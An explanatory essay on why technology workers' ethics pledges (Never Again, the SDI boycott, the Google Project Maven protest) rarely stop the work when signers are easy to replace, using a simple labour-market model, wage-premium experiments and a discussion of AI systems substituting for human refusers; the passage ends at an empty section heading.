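# Why ethics pledges by technology workers tend to fail when the workers are easy to replace

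## What the pledges promise and how to tell whether one has failed

An ethics pledge by technology workers is a public promise not to do a stated kind of work, such as building autonomous weapons or a database for deporting people. The signers speak only for themselves, and no body can punish one who later does the work. Since late 2016, engineers and designers in the United States have signed several such pledges, as well as appeals for new laws and letters asking managers to cancel contracts. Doctors and law professors have proposed that programmers swear something like the Hippocratic oath.

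An employer who loses one engineer can usually find another, and a customer whose supplier refuses work can go to another whose staff have not signed a pledge. How much this weakens a pledge depends on how hard the signers are to replace and on what they wanted the pledge to do, which is often less clear than the text suggests.

### Pledges, oaths, codes, petitions and appeals

These documents tend to look alike, a page of text above a column of names, but they put the burden on different people.

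A pledge commits its signers to refuse something, while a petition only asks their employer to act. The running list *AI Ethics & Transparency* includes many petitions, among them a June 2018 letter urging Microsoft to drop a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency, and letters from Google staff against military AI. If the employer refuses, people who signed such a letter can keep working there without breaking their word.

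An appeal to government moves the decision even further from the signer, though some texts combine an appeal with a refusal. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signers first call on governments to create laws against weapons that select and kill people without a human decision. In the absence of such laws, they promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed when Conn (2018) announced the launch in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, and the pledge now has 5,218 signatures. The organisers' definition excluded drones under human control and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, so many military engineers could have signed without changing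 jobs. A signer commits to even less with a pure appeal. The Future of Life Institute also hosts the *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. More than 134,000 people have signed this statement, which does not commit them to turning down any job.

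Oaths and codes of ethics come from the professions. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, treats an oath as a commitment to uphold moral principles and a code as a description of expected behaviour. A professional society usually writes the code for its members. Brans and Gallo, in *Ethics in OR/MS*, summarise the ten points of the code of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' society, which include rejecting bribes and disclosing dangers to the public. In medicine the oath supplements compulsory training and a regulator, and Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021), in *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians*, regard it as little more than a memorable reminder of that system. Chiodo suspects that doctors swear the oath because they already take ethics seriously, whereas the usual account is that the oath makes them do so.

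Operations research provides an example of an oath with no such system behind it. The field applies mathematical models to running organisations and grew out of military planning in the 1940s. In 2002 the Belgian researcher Jean-Pierre Brans proposed an "Oath of Prometheus" for its practitioners, which asked for fairness, devotion and honesty and treated researchers, teachers, decision-makers and consultants separately. The proposal led to a European working group on ethics, but only 75 researchers had signed the oath by 2009, according to Müller and colleagues, who cite the operations researcher Saul Gass. In *Ethical guidelines and codes in operations research*, Gass (2009) also found that the field's professional societies rarely adopted codes at all. The oath failed in the sense that few people signed it, but replacement was not the cause. It named no job that a signer had to refuse,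 so signing it left no vacancy for anyone else to fill.

The recent proposals for AI engineers fall somewhere between oath and pledge. The surgeon Dana Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*, drafted a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Most of its lines are general, such as promises to improve human life and to treat the people behind a dataset with dignity. In a few, the engineer promises not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse, and not to build systems designed to deceive, including deepfakes. Anyone who kept those promises would sooner or later have to turn down an assignment, and the draft doesn't address what happens if a colleague accepts it instead. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, addresses this problem by proposing that everybody who builds commercial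 AI products be required to hold a licence. In an interview with Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, she said that professional standing would let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign. Voluntary versions still attract few people. OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which accompanies a separate Oxford oath, has 97 confirmed signatories.

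### The Never Again pledge

The best-known pledge in the strict sense dates from December 2016. During his presidential campaign, Donald Trump told a reporter who asked about a database of Muslims in the United States that he would "certainly implement that". In late November, weeks after he won, a group of technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company. According to the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the messaging company Slack, left that meeting wondering how staff could best influence their own firms. Honeywell became the lead organiser of the pledge, with Ka-Ping Yee and Valerie Aurora as co-organisers. More than 50 people worked on it, according to neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*.

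The central promise was a narrow one, that signers would not help create databases of identifying information that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. The preamble added a refusal to facilitate mass deportations. Signers also promised to argue inside their organisations for collecting less data, destroying dangerous datasets and encrypting the rest. If they found misuse, they would first try to correct it with colleagues and managers, and if that failed they would speak out publicly. Signers with the authority to use every legal defence to stop the misuse would do so, and those without it would resign if their employer tried to force them to take part.

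About 60 people had signed when the pledge went public on 13 December. Fortune (2016) covered the launch as a protest on the eve of a meeting between Trump and technology executives. Etehad, in *Tech workers pledge to never build a database of Muslims*, put the number at about 590 by the next day. The count passed 2,500 within a week and had reached nearly 3,000 when the list closed. Neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here* explains that the list closed because verifying every signature by hand was starting to burn out the volunteers.

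The organisers described the pledge as "a personal, individual commitment". It needed no minimum number of signers to take effect, and the only penalty for breaking it was the disapproval of peers. They also asked supporters not to press anyone to sign, out of concern that signers could lose their jobs or be harassed, and that the most vulnerable had the most to lose. But a refusal can stop a project by leaving it short of staff only if nearly everyone who could do the job takes part, and the organisers had chosen not to use peer pressure, the most obvious way to recruit that many people.

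### Why the missing registry proves little

No Muslim registry followed. The ACLU account concludes that the activism "proved effective", since Apple, Google and Uber all said within days that they would refuse to help build one.

On 2 December, eleven days before the pledge's launch, The Intercept reported that only Twitter, out of nine technology companies, would say no to helping build a Muslim register; the Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge* entry lists the story. Several companies took a public position in the fortnight after that report. The pledge may well have helped to move them, though journalists were already asking the question and the executives' meeting at Trump Tower made silence awkward. Christian Today's *Twitter and Facebook Unite To Oppose Trump's Plan For Muslim Database* reported that Facebook said in the same week that nobody had asked it to build a register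 and that "of course we would not do so". A company that declines work nobody has offered gives up no revenue, so its refusal is poor evidence of what it would do if offered a contract.

The pledge could have prevented the registry by withholding labour only if somebody had set out to build one, run short of willing engineers, and given up. Nothing in the public record of those weeks suggests that this happened. In a statement carried on the site of Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred, Trump's transition team denied that he had ever advocated a register based on religion. The denial is hard to reconcile with his 2015 remark, but it suggests that the team was not looking for contractors to build a registry.

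Between 2002 and 2011 the US government ran something close to a registry, the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System. It required special registration of male visitors aged 16 and over from 25 countries. Eurasia Review's *Alien Registration Requirements* notes that observers have described all of them except North Korea as predominantly Muslim. The government took every country off the list in 2011 but kept the regulations, so a later administration could have restarted the programme without new public notice and comment, according to the immigration law firm Jackson Hertogs. On 23 December 2016, ten days after the pledge appeared, the outgoing administration ended that possibility by removing the regulations through the Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016).

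The department's stated reason weakens the case for crediting the engineers. It called the programme redundant because officials had been entering by hand data that automated systems already captured. If so, a register of visitors by nationality might have needed little or no new work from Silicon Valley, and a complete walkout at the signers' employers might not have stopped it.

The deportation clause is a better test because the customer was real. Google staff were petitioning against work for the US border agency in August 2019, and in February 2026 more than 800 of them urged the company to cancel any contracts with that agency or with ICE, according to headlines collected in *AI Ethics & Transparency*. These reports suggest that, nine years after the 2016 pledge, technology firms could still find staff to work on immigration enforcement, though they don't show whether any signer broke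 the pledge.

### What a signer might be trying to achieve

Whether a pledge failed depends on the aim, and people who sign the same text can have different ones.

The simplest aim of a pledge is to stop the work, since a database can't be built without engineers. A more modest aim is to delay the work or make it more expensive, so that the customer gets less for the money or loses interest. This is ordinary bargaining power. Following labour economists, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes it as the ability to impose losses on the other side while bearing one's own.

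Other signers mainly want to avoid taking part in wrongdoing themselves. In *A nerdocratic oath*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a promise that begins "I will never allow anyone else to make me a cog", and resolved to do his part for a project only if its broader goals were at worst morally neutral. Because the promise covers only his own conduct, he can keep it whatever anyone else does.

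The remaining aim is to send a signal to managers, colleagues, the public or lawmakers. Aurora thought the indirect effects of Never Again might outweigh the direct ones, because executives watch closely for causes that move their staff. Explaining their theory of change on neveragain.tech, the organisers called a signature a public commitment, a request for peers to hold the signer accountable, an invitation to organise and a message of hope. They did not mention depriving a project of labour in that passage, although elsewhere they spoke of preventing the databases. The weapons pledge also emphasised signalling. Conn reported that its signatories hoped to encourage an international agreement and that its chief promoter, the physicist Max Tegmark, wanted to stigmatise the weapons.

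### What replacement does to each aim

*Replaceability* is how quickly, cheaply and fully an employer can get someone or something else to do a refuser's work. The *offset share* is the fraction of the refused work that others do, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A person is *pivotal* when their choice alone decides whether the outcome happens.

Suppose a contractor needs eight engineers for a year to build a database and has ten who could do it. If two of the eight refuse, the two spare engineers take their places and do all the refused work, so the offset share is 1 and neither refuser was pivotal. Then a third refuses, and no spare engineers are left. If seven people can still deliver a cut-down version, others have covered two of the three vacant places and the offset share is two thirds. If the job needs eight and the firm can hire nobody, the project fails and the offset share drops to 0.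 Each of the three refusers is then pivotal, since any one of them could have saved the project by staying. But if the firm can hire an outsider within a month, the project survives, and the three refusers have given up their jobs to delay it by at most a month.

When hiring is easy, then, refusing to do the work fails outright as a way to stop it. Refusal can still delay the work, but only for as long as the employer needs to find and train a replacement. It still keeps the worker's hands clean completely, because someone who refuses to build the database has not built it, even if a successor does. It also mostly still works as a signal, since newspapers can report a resignation whether or not the firm fills the post, and sometimes the hiring of a replacement is what makes the resignation newsworthy. The exception is a signal to management that consists only of "you will lose us", which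 carries little weight if management does not mind.

### The claim, and what would count against it

A pledge by some of the workers will seldom stop the work, however sincere they are, if their employer or its rivals can quickly find able non-signers at little extra cost. The pledge has a better chance when replacements are scarcer, slower to find or more expensive, or when nearly everyone who can do the job has signed.

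Testing the claim requires cases where someone wanted the work and would pay for it, signers refused to do it, and we know whether another firm took it up, so a list of projects that were never built is not enough. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a series of funded projects that easily replaced workers ended by refusing, with no lost budget or change in the law to explain the result. If managers regularly cancelled such projects out of embarrassment while qualified applicants were available, pessimism about pledges would be wrong even if the workers were as easy to replace as the claim says. The claim would also be weaker if nearly all the specialists in a scarce field refused and the work still went ahead on schedule, because replaceability would then not explain why pledges fail.

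One recorded success seems to fit, because the signatories were hard to replace. In April 2018, Belfield recounts, 50 signatories announced a boycott of all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean research university, over fears that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. Belfield attributes the AI community's successes of those years to a shared culture and to bargaining power, since demand for AI specialists far exceeded supply. A university also cannot easily replace respected collaborators at other institutions. But KAIST's clarification does not establish that the boycott stopped a project, and the same uncertainty applies to the registry. Settling the question for KAIST would require knowing what the centre had agreed to build before the boycott began.

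## How the labour market fills a refuser's place

The contractor in the earlier example had only ten engineers to draw on. A real employer who runs short can raise pay to attract people who were doing something else. How much of the refused work others end up doing depends on how many people the higher pay attracts and how quickly the customer's demand falls as the price rises.

Economists use elasticities to describe how workers and employers respond to a change in the wage. When the wage rises by one per cent, the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the labour on offer grows, and the elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the labour employers want to hire shrinks.

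### From a walkout to a new wage

If 100 engineers do some kind of work at the going wage and ten of them sign a pledge and leave, employers still want 100 people at that wage but can find only 90. They bid against each other, and the wage rises. The higher wage attracts some non-signers who previously preferred other jobs, but it also makes the work more expensive, so some customers buy less of it. The wage stops rising once the number of people employers want matches the number willing to do the work. The total amount of work falls, but by less than the ten engineers used to do.

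To put numbers on this, let L be the amount of labour and w the wage. Demand is L = A·w^(−d) and supply is L = B·w^e, where A and B set the size of the market, d is the elasticity of demand and e the elasticity of supply. If signers withdraw a share s of the labour that would have been on offer at each wage, supply becomes L = (1 − s)·B·w^e. In the new balance the two are equal:

A·w^(−d) = (1 − s)·B·w^e

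Solving for w and dividing by the old wage gives

new wage ÷ old wage = (1 − s)^(−1/(d+e))

and putting that wage back into the demand curve gives

new work ÷ old work = (1 − s)^(d/(d+e))

If signers withdraw a small share s of the labour supply, the work done falls by roughly s·d/(d+e), where d and e measure how strongly demand and supply respond to the wage. The offset share, meaning the share of the withdrawn work that others take on, is about e/(d+e). It is close to 1 when supply responds much more strongly than demand. If the supply of able people can't grow at all (e = 0), the offset share is zero and each refusal reduces the work done by the full amount withdrawn. A customer who wants a fixed amount of work at any price (d = 0) will get all of it, as long as some non-signers will do more for more money.

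The table shows one case in which workers are easy to replace and another in which their skills are scarce. The elasticities are round numbers chosen for contrast and do not describe any real group of engineers.

| Case | Share withdrawn (s) | Rise in wage | Fall in total work | Offset share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy replacement (d = 0.5, e = 2) | 10% | 4% | 2% | 0.79 |
| Scarce skills (d = 1, e = 0.1) | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.09 |
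| Easy replacement (d = 0.5, e = 2) | 60% | 44% | 17% | 0.72 |
| Scarce skills (d = 1, e = 0.1) | 60% | 130% | 57% | 0.06 |

When engineers are easy to replace, non-signers take over about eight of the ten engineers' worth of work that signers give up. The pledge raises employers' total wage bill by about 2 per cent, and they get 2 per cent less work. Most of the extra pay goes to people who did not sign. When skills are scarce, non-signers take over less than one engineer's worth of the work.

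The 60 per cent rows need more caution, because an elasticity can't be expected to stay constant while the wage more than doubles. But they do show that many workers must refuse before a pledge has much effect where replacements are plentiful, since five sixths of the work still goes ahead when 60 per cent of the workforce refuses to do it.

The model also assumes that work shrinks gradually as people leave, but a project that needs a minimum crew may survive nine departures and collapse at the tenth. The formula describes the market after it has settled, so it leaves out the delay while employers search for replacements.

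### Why the withdrawn share is often close to zero

The share s counts only labour that would otherwise have gone into this particular work, so it can be far smaller than the share of the profession that signs. If a thousand people sign but none of them would have applied for the job, s is zero.

Suppose 30 per cent of qualified engineers sign a pledge, but even without it the signers would have been only a tenth as likely as their colleagues to take the job. Then for every 70 non-signers who would have taken it, three signers would have. The signers' share of those willing to take the job, s, is therefore 3 out of 73, or about 4 per cent, and with easy replacement the pledge reduces the work done by less than 1 per cent. Few of the nearly 3,000 people who signed the Never Again pledge are likely to have considered applying to build a Muslim registry.

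Pledge organisers recruit most easily among people who object to the work, but many of those people were already avoiding it.

### The pledge against Star Wars

The best historical test is the refusal by thousands of American physicists and engineers to work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a funded research programme nicknamed Star Wars. Organisers documented the refusal department by department. The programme followed President Ronald Reagan's 1983 proposal for a shield against nuclear missiles, much of it based in space. In March 1985 its officials invited universities to take part. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, described the terms in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986). The programme offered money for 17 narrow areas of research, with individual grants only for a short introductory period, after which the work had to fit into a larger consortium.

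That June, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a petition among Cornell faculty. They argued in it that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", Physics Today reported the following month. A similar drive at the University of Illinois later merged with theirs. Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society. They also hoped to persuade the public and Congress, and warned that their participation would lend the programme their institutions' good name.

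At one university alone, 200 people had signed the pledge by October 1985, and the petition was still circulating, according to The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). By May 1986 the total was 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That autumn the organisers counted nearly 7,000 signers, including almost 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 top physics departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*.

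The share of academic physicists who signed the pledge might have been enough to stop the shield if academics had been building it, but they were a small part of the workforce. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic research, and that he believed only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed. He had an interest in playing down the boycott, but the organisers' own choices support his account of who was missing. About a dozen scientists, several of them also prominent signers or critics, started a separate letter for staff at industrial and government laboratories. They left out any promise to refuse SDI money because laboratory staff had little control over their funding, and for some of them a pledge would have meant promising to resign. The letter instead asked Congress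 to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists and engineers had signed it by October 1986.

Few of the people doing the work therefore refused, and most of those who had little to lose by refusing weren't doing it. Suppose, for illustration, that university physicists would have done a twentieth of the work and that 60 per cent of them signed. Then s was at most 3 per cent, even if every signer would otherwise have taken the money. The physicist Richard Ruquist did resign from a major SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticise the programme in public. Nearly two years into the boycott, he wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars And A Good Job* that he might be the first person to leave the defence establishment for that reason.

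Even the university money attracted other applicants. By August 1985 academic scientists had sent the SDI office close to 2,000 applications, and an official there said his colleagues were "enthused by the overwhelming response", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *`Star wars' stirs debate at colleges*. Some applicants had no objection to missile defence. Others disliked heavy military spending on science but saw no other way to keep their laboratories running. Kistiakowsky estimated that support for other basic research had fallen by about 8 per cent in a single year. In terms of the model, this fall pushed non-signers towards SDI without the office having to offer more money. However, the application figure dates from the boycott's first summer, when petitions were circulating at only about a dozen universities, and it doesn't measure the quality of the applicants.

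Military work could also reach a campus without a professor applying for it. Writing in the activist magazine *Science for the People* in 1988, LeRoy described off-campus research centres that took Pentagon contracts, split off the unclassified parts and passed them to universities whose rules barred secret work. One such centre, the Houston Area Research Center, had a project to prepare a proposal for the SDI office. By LeRoy's account, many professors and students did not know that the Pentagon was paying for their work. Scientists can hardly keep a pledge to refuse certain funding if subcontracting hides its source.

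SDI kept growing. Its annual appropriation doubled from $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to $2.8 billion in 1986, then rose to $4.0 billion in 1990, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. The Congressional Budget Office reported that the programme's share of the Pentagon's research and development money rose from 3.7 per cent in 1984 to 8.7 per cent in 1987.

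Yet Congress gave the president less for SDI than he asked for in each of those years, and some of the organisers were counting on Congress. John Kogut, an Illinois physicist who helped to start the petition drive, told The Christian Science Monitor that slowing the programme would give Congress time to reassess it and then scuttle it. The budget figures are partly consistent with his hope. For fiscal 1985, before the pledge existed, Congress appropriated 22 per cent less than the request. The gap was 24 per cent for 1986 and 33 per cent for 1987, which began as the pledge neared 7,000 signatures, but it narrowed to 13 per cent by 1990. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* estimated that SDI had received only half of the $26 billion in the original plan over its first five years.

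The physicists may have contributed to Congress's cuts to funding requests for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). But Congress was already making cuts before they organised, the requests were growing steeply, and members were also worried about the programme's cost and its effect on arms control. Any effect the physicists had came from persuading the people who paid for the work. There is no record of SDI having to drop a project because it could not find physicists.

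The boycott doesn't show whether physicists are easy to replace, because it never emptied the laboratories. A better clue comes from the 1970s, when the military cut its funding of university research by nearly two thirds. Gross, in *Retreating from Science*, found that fewer people with doctorates went into the defence industry afterwards. In the fields most exposed to the cuts, patenting of science-based defence inventions rose at first and then declined over a long period. This isn't a test of refusal, since it was the funder who withdrew, but it does suggest that universities supply newly trained specialists whom the defence industry can't quickly get elsewhere. Professors who refused military work for twenty years, and so trained nobody in it, might reduce the supply of labour more than they would by staying out of a single programme.

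### Who takes the work, and for how much

The model treats non-signers as one group whose members respond only to pay. In practice, some people mind a job more than others, and those who mind it least tend to take it. Adam Smith thought this was why opera singers and dancers earned so much in 1776. Their trade was disreputable, and he expected that if public opinion softened, more people would apply and pay would fall.

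In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) looked for both higher pay and this sorting of workers in Swiss wage data, two laboratory labour markets and a survey.

The researchers asked people to rate how immoral various industries were and matched the ratings to the hourly pay of tens of thousands of employees between 2010 and 2016. They chose the industries themselves, including some they expected people to rate as immoral, such as weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and the granting of credit. After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties, location, industry size and other characteristics, they found that pay was 14.8 per cent higher in industries rated one standard deviation more immoral. In case they had unconsciously picked convenient industries, they had research assistants who did not know the research question draw up a separate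 list of 50. On that list the premium was 7.4 per cent with students' ratings and 9.1 per cent with those of a representative sample.

These are correlations, and industries that people dislike may differ in ways the researchers could not observe. But if a 9.1 per cent wage premium were entirely due to moral reluctance, the demand curve implies that employers would buy about 4 per cent less labour than if nobody minded the work when d = 0.5, and about 8 per cent less when d = 1, so a large premium can accompany a small change in what the industry produces.

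The researchers used laboratory markets to vary the morality of a job while keeping everything else the same. In an experiment with 240 students, hired workers advised a "client" who had to choose one of ten options. Nine options paid the client and funded a malaria treatment for a child through UNICEF, and the tenth paid the client nothing and took a treatment away. Workers hired in the neutral markets had to recommend a particular good option, while those hired in the immoral markets had to recommend the harmful one, on a form falsely stating that it would save the most children and pay the client best. Each market had six workers who named their wages over 15 rounds, and everyone could see who had taken the work, identified by photograph.

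The students had earlier played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at a possible cost to a partner and to the UNICEF donation. About 28 per cent lied for gain, and nearly all the others reported every roll truthfully.

When the job was neutral, almost everyone offered to work, and the liars and the honest group found work equally often. When it was immoral, the liars offered to work 91 per cent of the time and the honest group 62 per cent, and the liars were 27 percentage points more likely to have a job in any round. The immoral job paid on average 2.58 Swiss francs a round more than the neutral one, whose wage settled near 2.90. The gap between the groups widened over the rounds, although the refusers saw others collect the money.

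Refusal also reduced the harm in that market. Firms filled about 1.2 fewer jobs a round than in the neutral markets, roughly a quarter of the total, even though nobody had organised a pledge. But the refusers had an advantage that few real ones have, because no outsider could enter the market. Only the others among the six could replace them, and a second unit of work cost each person more than twice as much as the first.

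In a later experiment, Schneider and colleagues built a market in which refusal could achieve nothing. The 354 participants could take jobs that involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths among American children and moving donations from Everytown, a gun-safety charity, to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun restrictions. There were exactly four such jobs in every round, and simulated workers would fill any that people turned down. The offset share was therefore 1 by design, and the participants knew it. Anybody who cared only about the outcome still had a reason to apply, because a participant who took the job could reduce the donation moved by paying 0.20 francs, which the simulated workers never did.

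Many honest participants still avoided the gun job. Honest participants as a group asked for it in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 97 per cent for the liars, and when they asked, they wanted an average of 1.98 francs, compared with 1.13 for the liars. The liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have the job. Over the last five rounds it paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times the wage for the opposite job, which spread the truth and moved money to the gun-safety side. One participant gave up the whole session and its earnings, knowing that this would not change either charity's final donation.

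A person can therefore keep a pledge sincerely and steadily without changing how much of the work gets done. Refusals do make employers pay more, but the extra money goes to the least reluctant workers. The researchers point out that this perversely rewards people for being willing to do the most harmful jobs.

Sorting might also make the work itself more harmful. Across the gun markets and their mirror image, honest participants chose the costlier, kinder option in 40 per cent of the jobs they did, and liars chose it in 16 per cent. If the honest people who refused would have behaved like those who accepted, each gun job that passed from an honest person to a liar added about 0.10 francs of expected harm. For comparison, each gun job shifted the balance between the charities by 0.80 to 1.20 francs.

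The researchers therefore predicted less kindness in the gun jobs than in the mirror-image good jobs, but they found the opposite. Workers spent money to reduce the harm in about 34 per cent of the gun jobs, but to increase the benefit in only 17 per cent of the good ones. The researchers tentatively offer three explanations. The gun jobs paid better, so people could more easily afford to spend the money, and once the researchers allowed for pay, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. People may also have been trying to feel better about themselves after taking a bad job, or have felt that a good job earned them the right to be selfish. Whichever explanation is right, the person who fills a refuser's place won't necessarily do the job as callously as possible.

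In a survey several days before the malaria experiment, the students rated their willingness to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies. Those who later lied for gain were more willing than the others to work in industries and for companies that outsiders considered immoral. The gaps were modest, at most about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concern stated intentions.

All of the laboratory evidence comes from students playing for small sums. Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered the malaria experiment three years after they ran the sessions, so the registration could not commit them to an analysis in advance. They registered the gun experiment beforehand, and it produced the same pattern of pay and sorting.

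### Engineers and AI researchers in 2026

How easily technology workers can be replaced has changed since the first big protests. In August 2018, after Google had agreed not to renew a Pentagon drone contract that thousands of its staff opposed, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts contrasted engineers with cafeteria workers and janitors, whom a boss can fire and replace. "They're not easily replaceable," Crockford said of some tech workers in The Christian Science Monitor's *In tech worker dissent, signs of a broader shift*.

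At the time companies were hiring as fast as they could. Then Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 the following March, and Google announced about 12,000 in between. Layoffs on that scale put experienced people on the market who can start soon and will accept a job without a large raise. For ordinary software work, this raises e, making a refuser easier to replace. In July 2026, the subtitle of In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* called the tech workforce "increasingly precarious".

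The article's main example is Hossam Nasr, who joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure, its cloud service. He later discovered that the Israeli military was using Azure, helped start a protest group, and in October 2024 organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed him the next day for organising, rather than for refusing a task. A company that expected trouble filling the post might have hesitated, but a single dismissal doesn't show how hard he was to replace.

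Nasr's case also shows a difficulty with the argument that s is close to zero. He did not know he was doing military work, so he had not avoided it. When a general product such as cloud storage acquires a military customer, the people who object already work there and have not had the chance to sort themselves into other jobs. A pledge among such staff withdraws labour that the employer was using. It still needs enough objectors to join, and In These Times, a magazine sympathetic to the protesters, puts them at a small fraction of the workforce.

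Top AI researchers are in a different market. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor's offers and may have exaggerated, but companies do not discuss sums like that for people they can find among recent graduates. The industry cannot produce more researchers with years of experience on the largest models within a few months, so for the industry as a whole e is low in the short run. If most of these researchers refused a kind of work, the scarce-skills row of the table would be the better guide.

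Refusers have less leverage against a single company, because it can hire from its competitors. Higher pay may barely increase the total supply of top researchers but still draw many of them to one laboratory. High pay is therefore a sign both that the skill is scarce and that employers will spend heavily to fill a gap. A laboratory may be able to replace a small group of refusers by outbidding its competitors, but scarcity makes a large group spread across all the laboratories harder to replace.

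### When the replacement is a machine

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so an employer with a vacancy may not need to find someone who hasn't signed the pledge.

In the model, an AI system caps the wage, because employers switch to it once human labour costs more for the same work. In the scarce-skills case, a 10 per cent withdrawal cut the work by 9 per cent. If an AI system can do that work for 3 per cent more than the original wage, the wage rises by only 3 per cent. Total work then falls by about 3 per cent, the AI does nearly 7 per cent of the original amount, and the offset share rises from 0.09 to about 0.7. Most of the refusers' work is therefore replaced, even though human workers are as scarce as before.

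The simulated workers in the gun experiment put this kind of ceiling on wages, because they would take any job at 15 francs. That was so far above the going wage of about one franc that people still did most of the work. The lower the ceiling, the more AI weakens a refusal, and the ceiling varies from task to task.

The ceiling on pay is lowest for work that someone can specify in writing and check by running it, which includes much ordinary programming. A nearly ideal example is a database that merges personal records from several sources, which Never Again signers promised not to build. The ceiling is higher where the job depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as why an old system fails every March. Employers still pay well for human judgement in the research that produces the most advanced models, though the laboratories are working hard to automate that too.

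Some tasks stay with people because rules require it, not because they need human skill. Somebody has to hold the security clearance, give the AI system access to the data and approve the result. If everyone with that authority refused, they could stop a project that AI could otherwise finish, at least until the employer authorised someone else.

AI can also raise the number of engineers who must refuse before a contractor is short of staff. The contractor in the earlier example needed eight engineers and had ten who could do the job, so three refusals left it short. If AI tools let three engineers do the work of eight, the same contractor falls short only when eight of the ten refuse. The three it needs can be the ones who mind the job least.

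A contractor may be able to use an AI system, which has signed no pledge, for work that its employees refuse. This depends partly on the seller's terms and on whether a competitor sells a similar system on easier terms.

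## How rival firms take the work that one firm's staff refuse

Sometimes the refusers are too many or too valuable to replace, and their employer turns the contract down. The customer still has the budget and can offer the contract to another firm. Whether the work goes ahead then depends on that firm's engineers and executives, who don't answer to the refusers. The Pentagon's AI purchases are a long-running test of this, because they began in 2017 and different firms have refused parts of the work at different times.

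### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to build software that could pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, which analysts had been doing by eye. Google joined later that year, and the press reported its role in March 2018. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned.

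The protesters got much of what they wanted. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published Google's AI principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

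Giving in to its staff cost Google little at the time. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

Project Maven continued without Google. Anduril, a defence start-up, was working on it before Google's contract ended. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, took over a large part, and Amazon and Microsoft took subcontracts. In 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the original project, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion. The switch may have caused some delay and loss of quality, since few firms in 2018 could match Google's researchers in image recognition. But for anyone who signed to keep AI out of drone warfare, rival firms offset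 nearly all of the effect of Google's withdrawal.

In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. Microsoft won the contract. After a long legal fight, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI and in 2022 divided a successor, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

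On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not mention lost contracts, so any claim that rivals' sales led Google to drop the rule is a guess. Still, the rule had cost Google revenue without stopping the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, which is hard to defend to shareholders every year. The 2018 signers had asked for a company policy and got one that lasted six years and eight months, but they had no way to make Google keep it.

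### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

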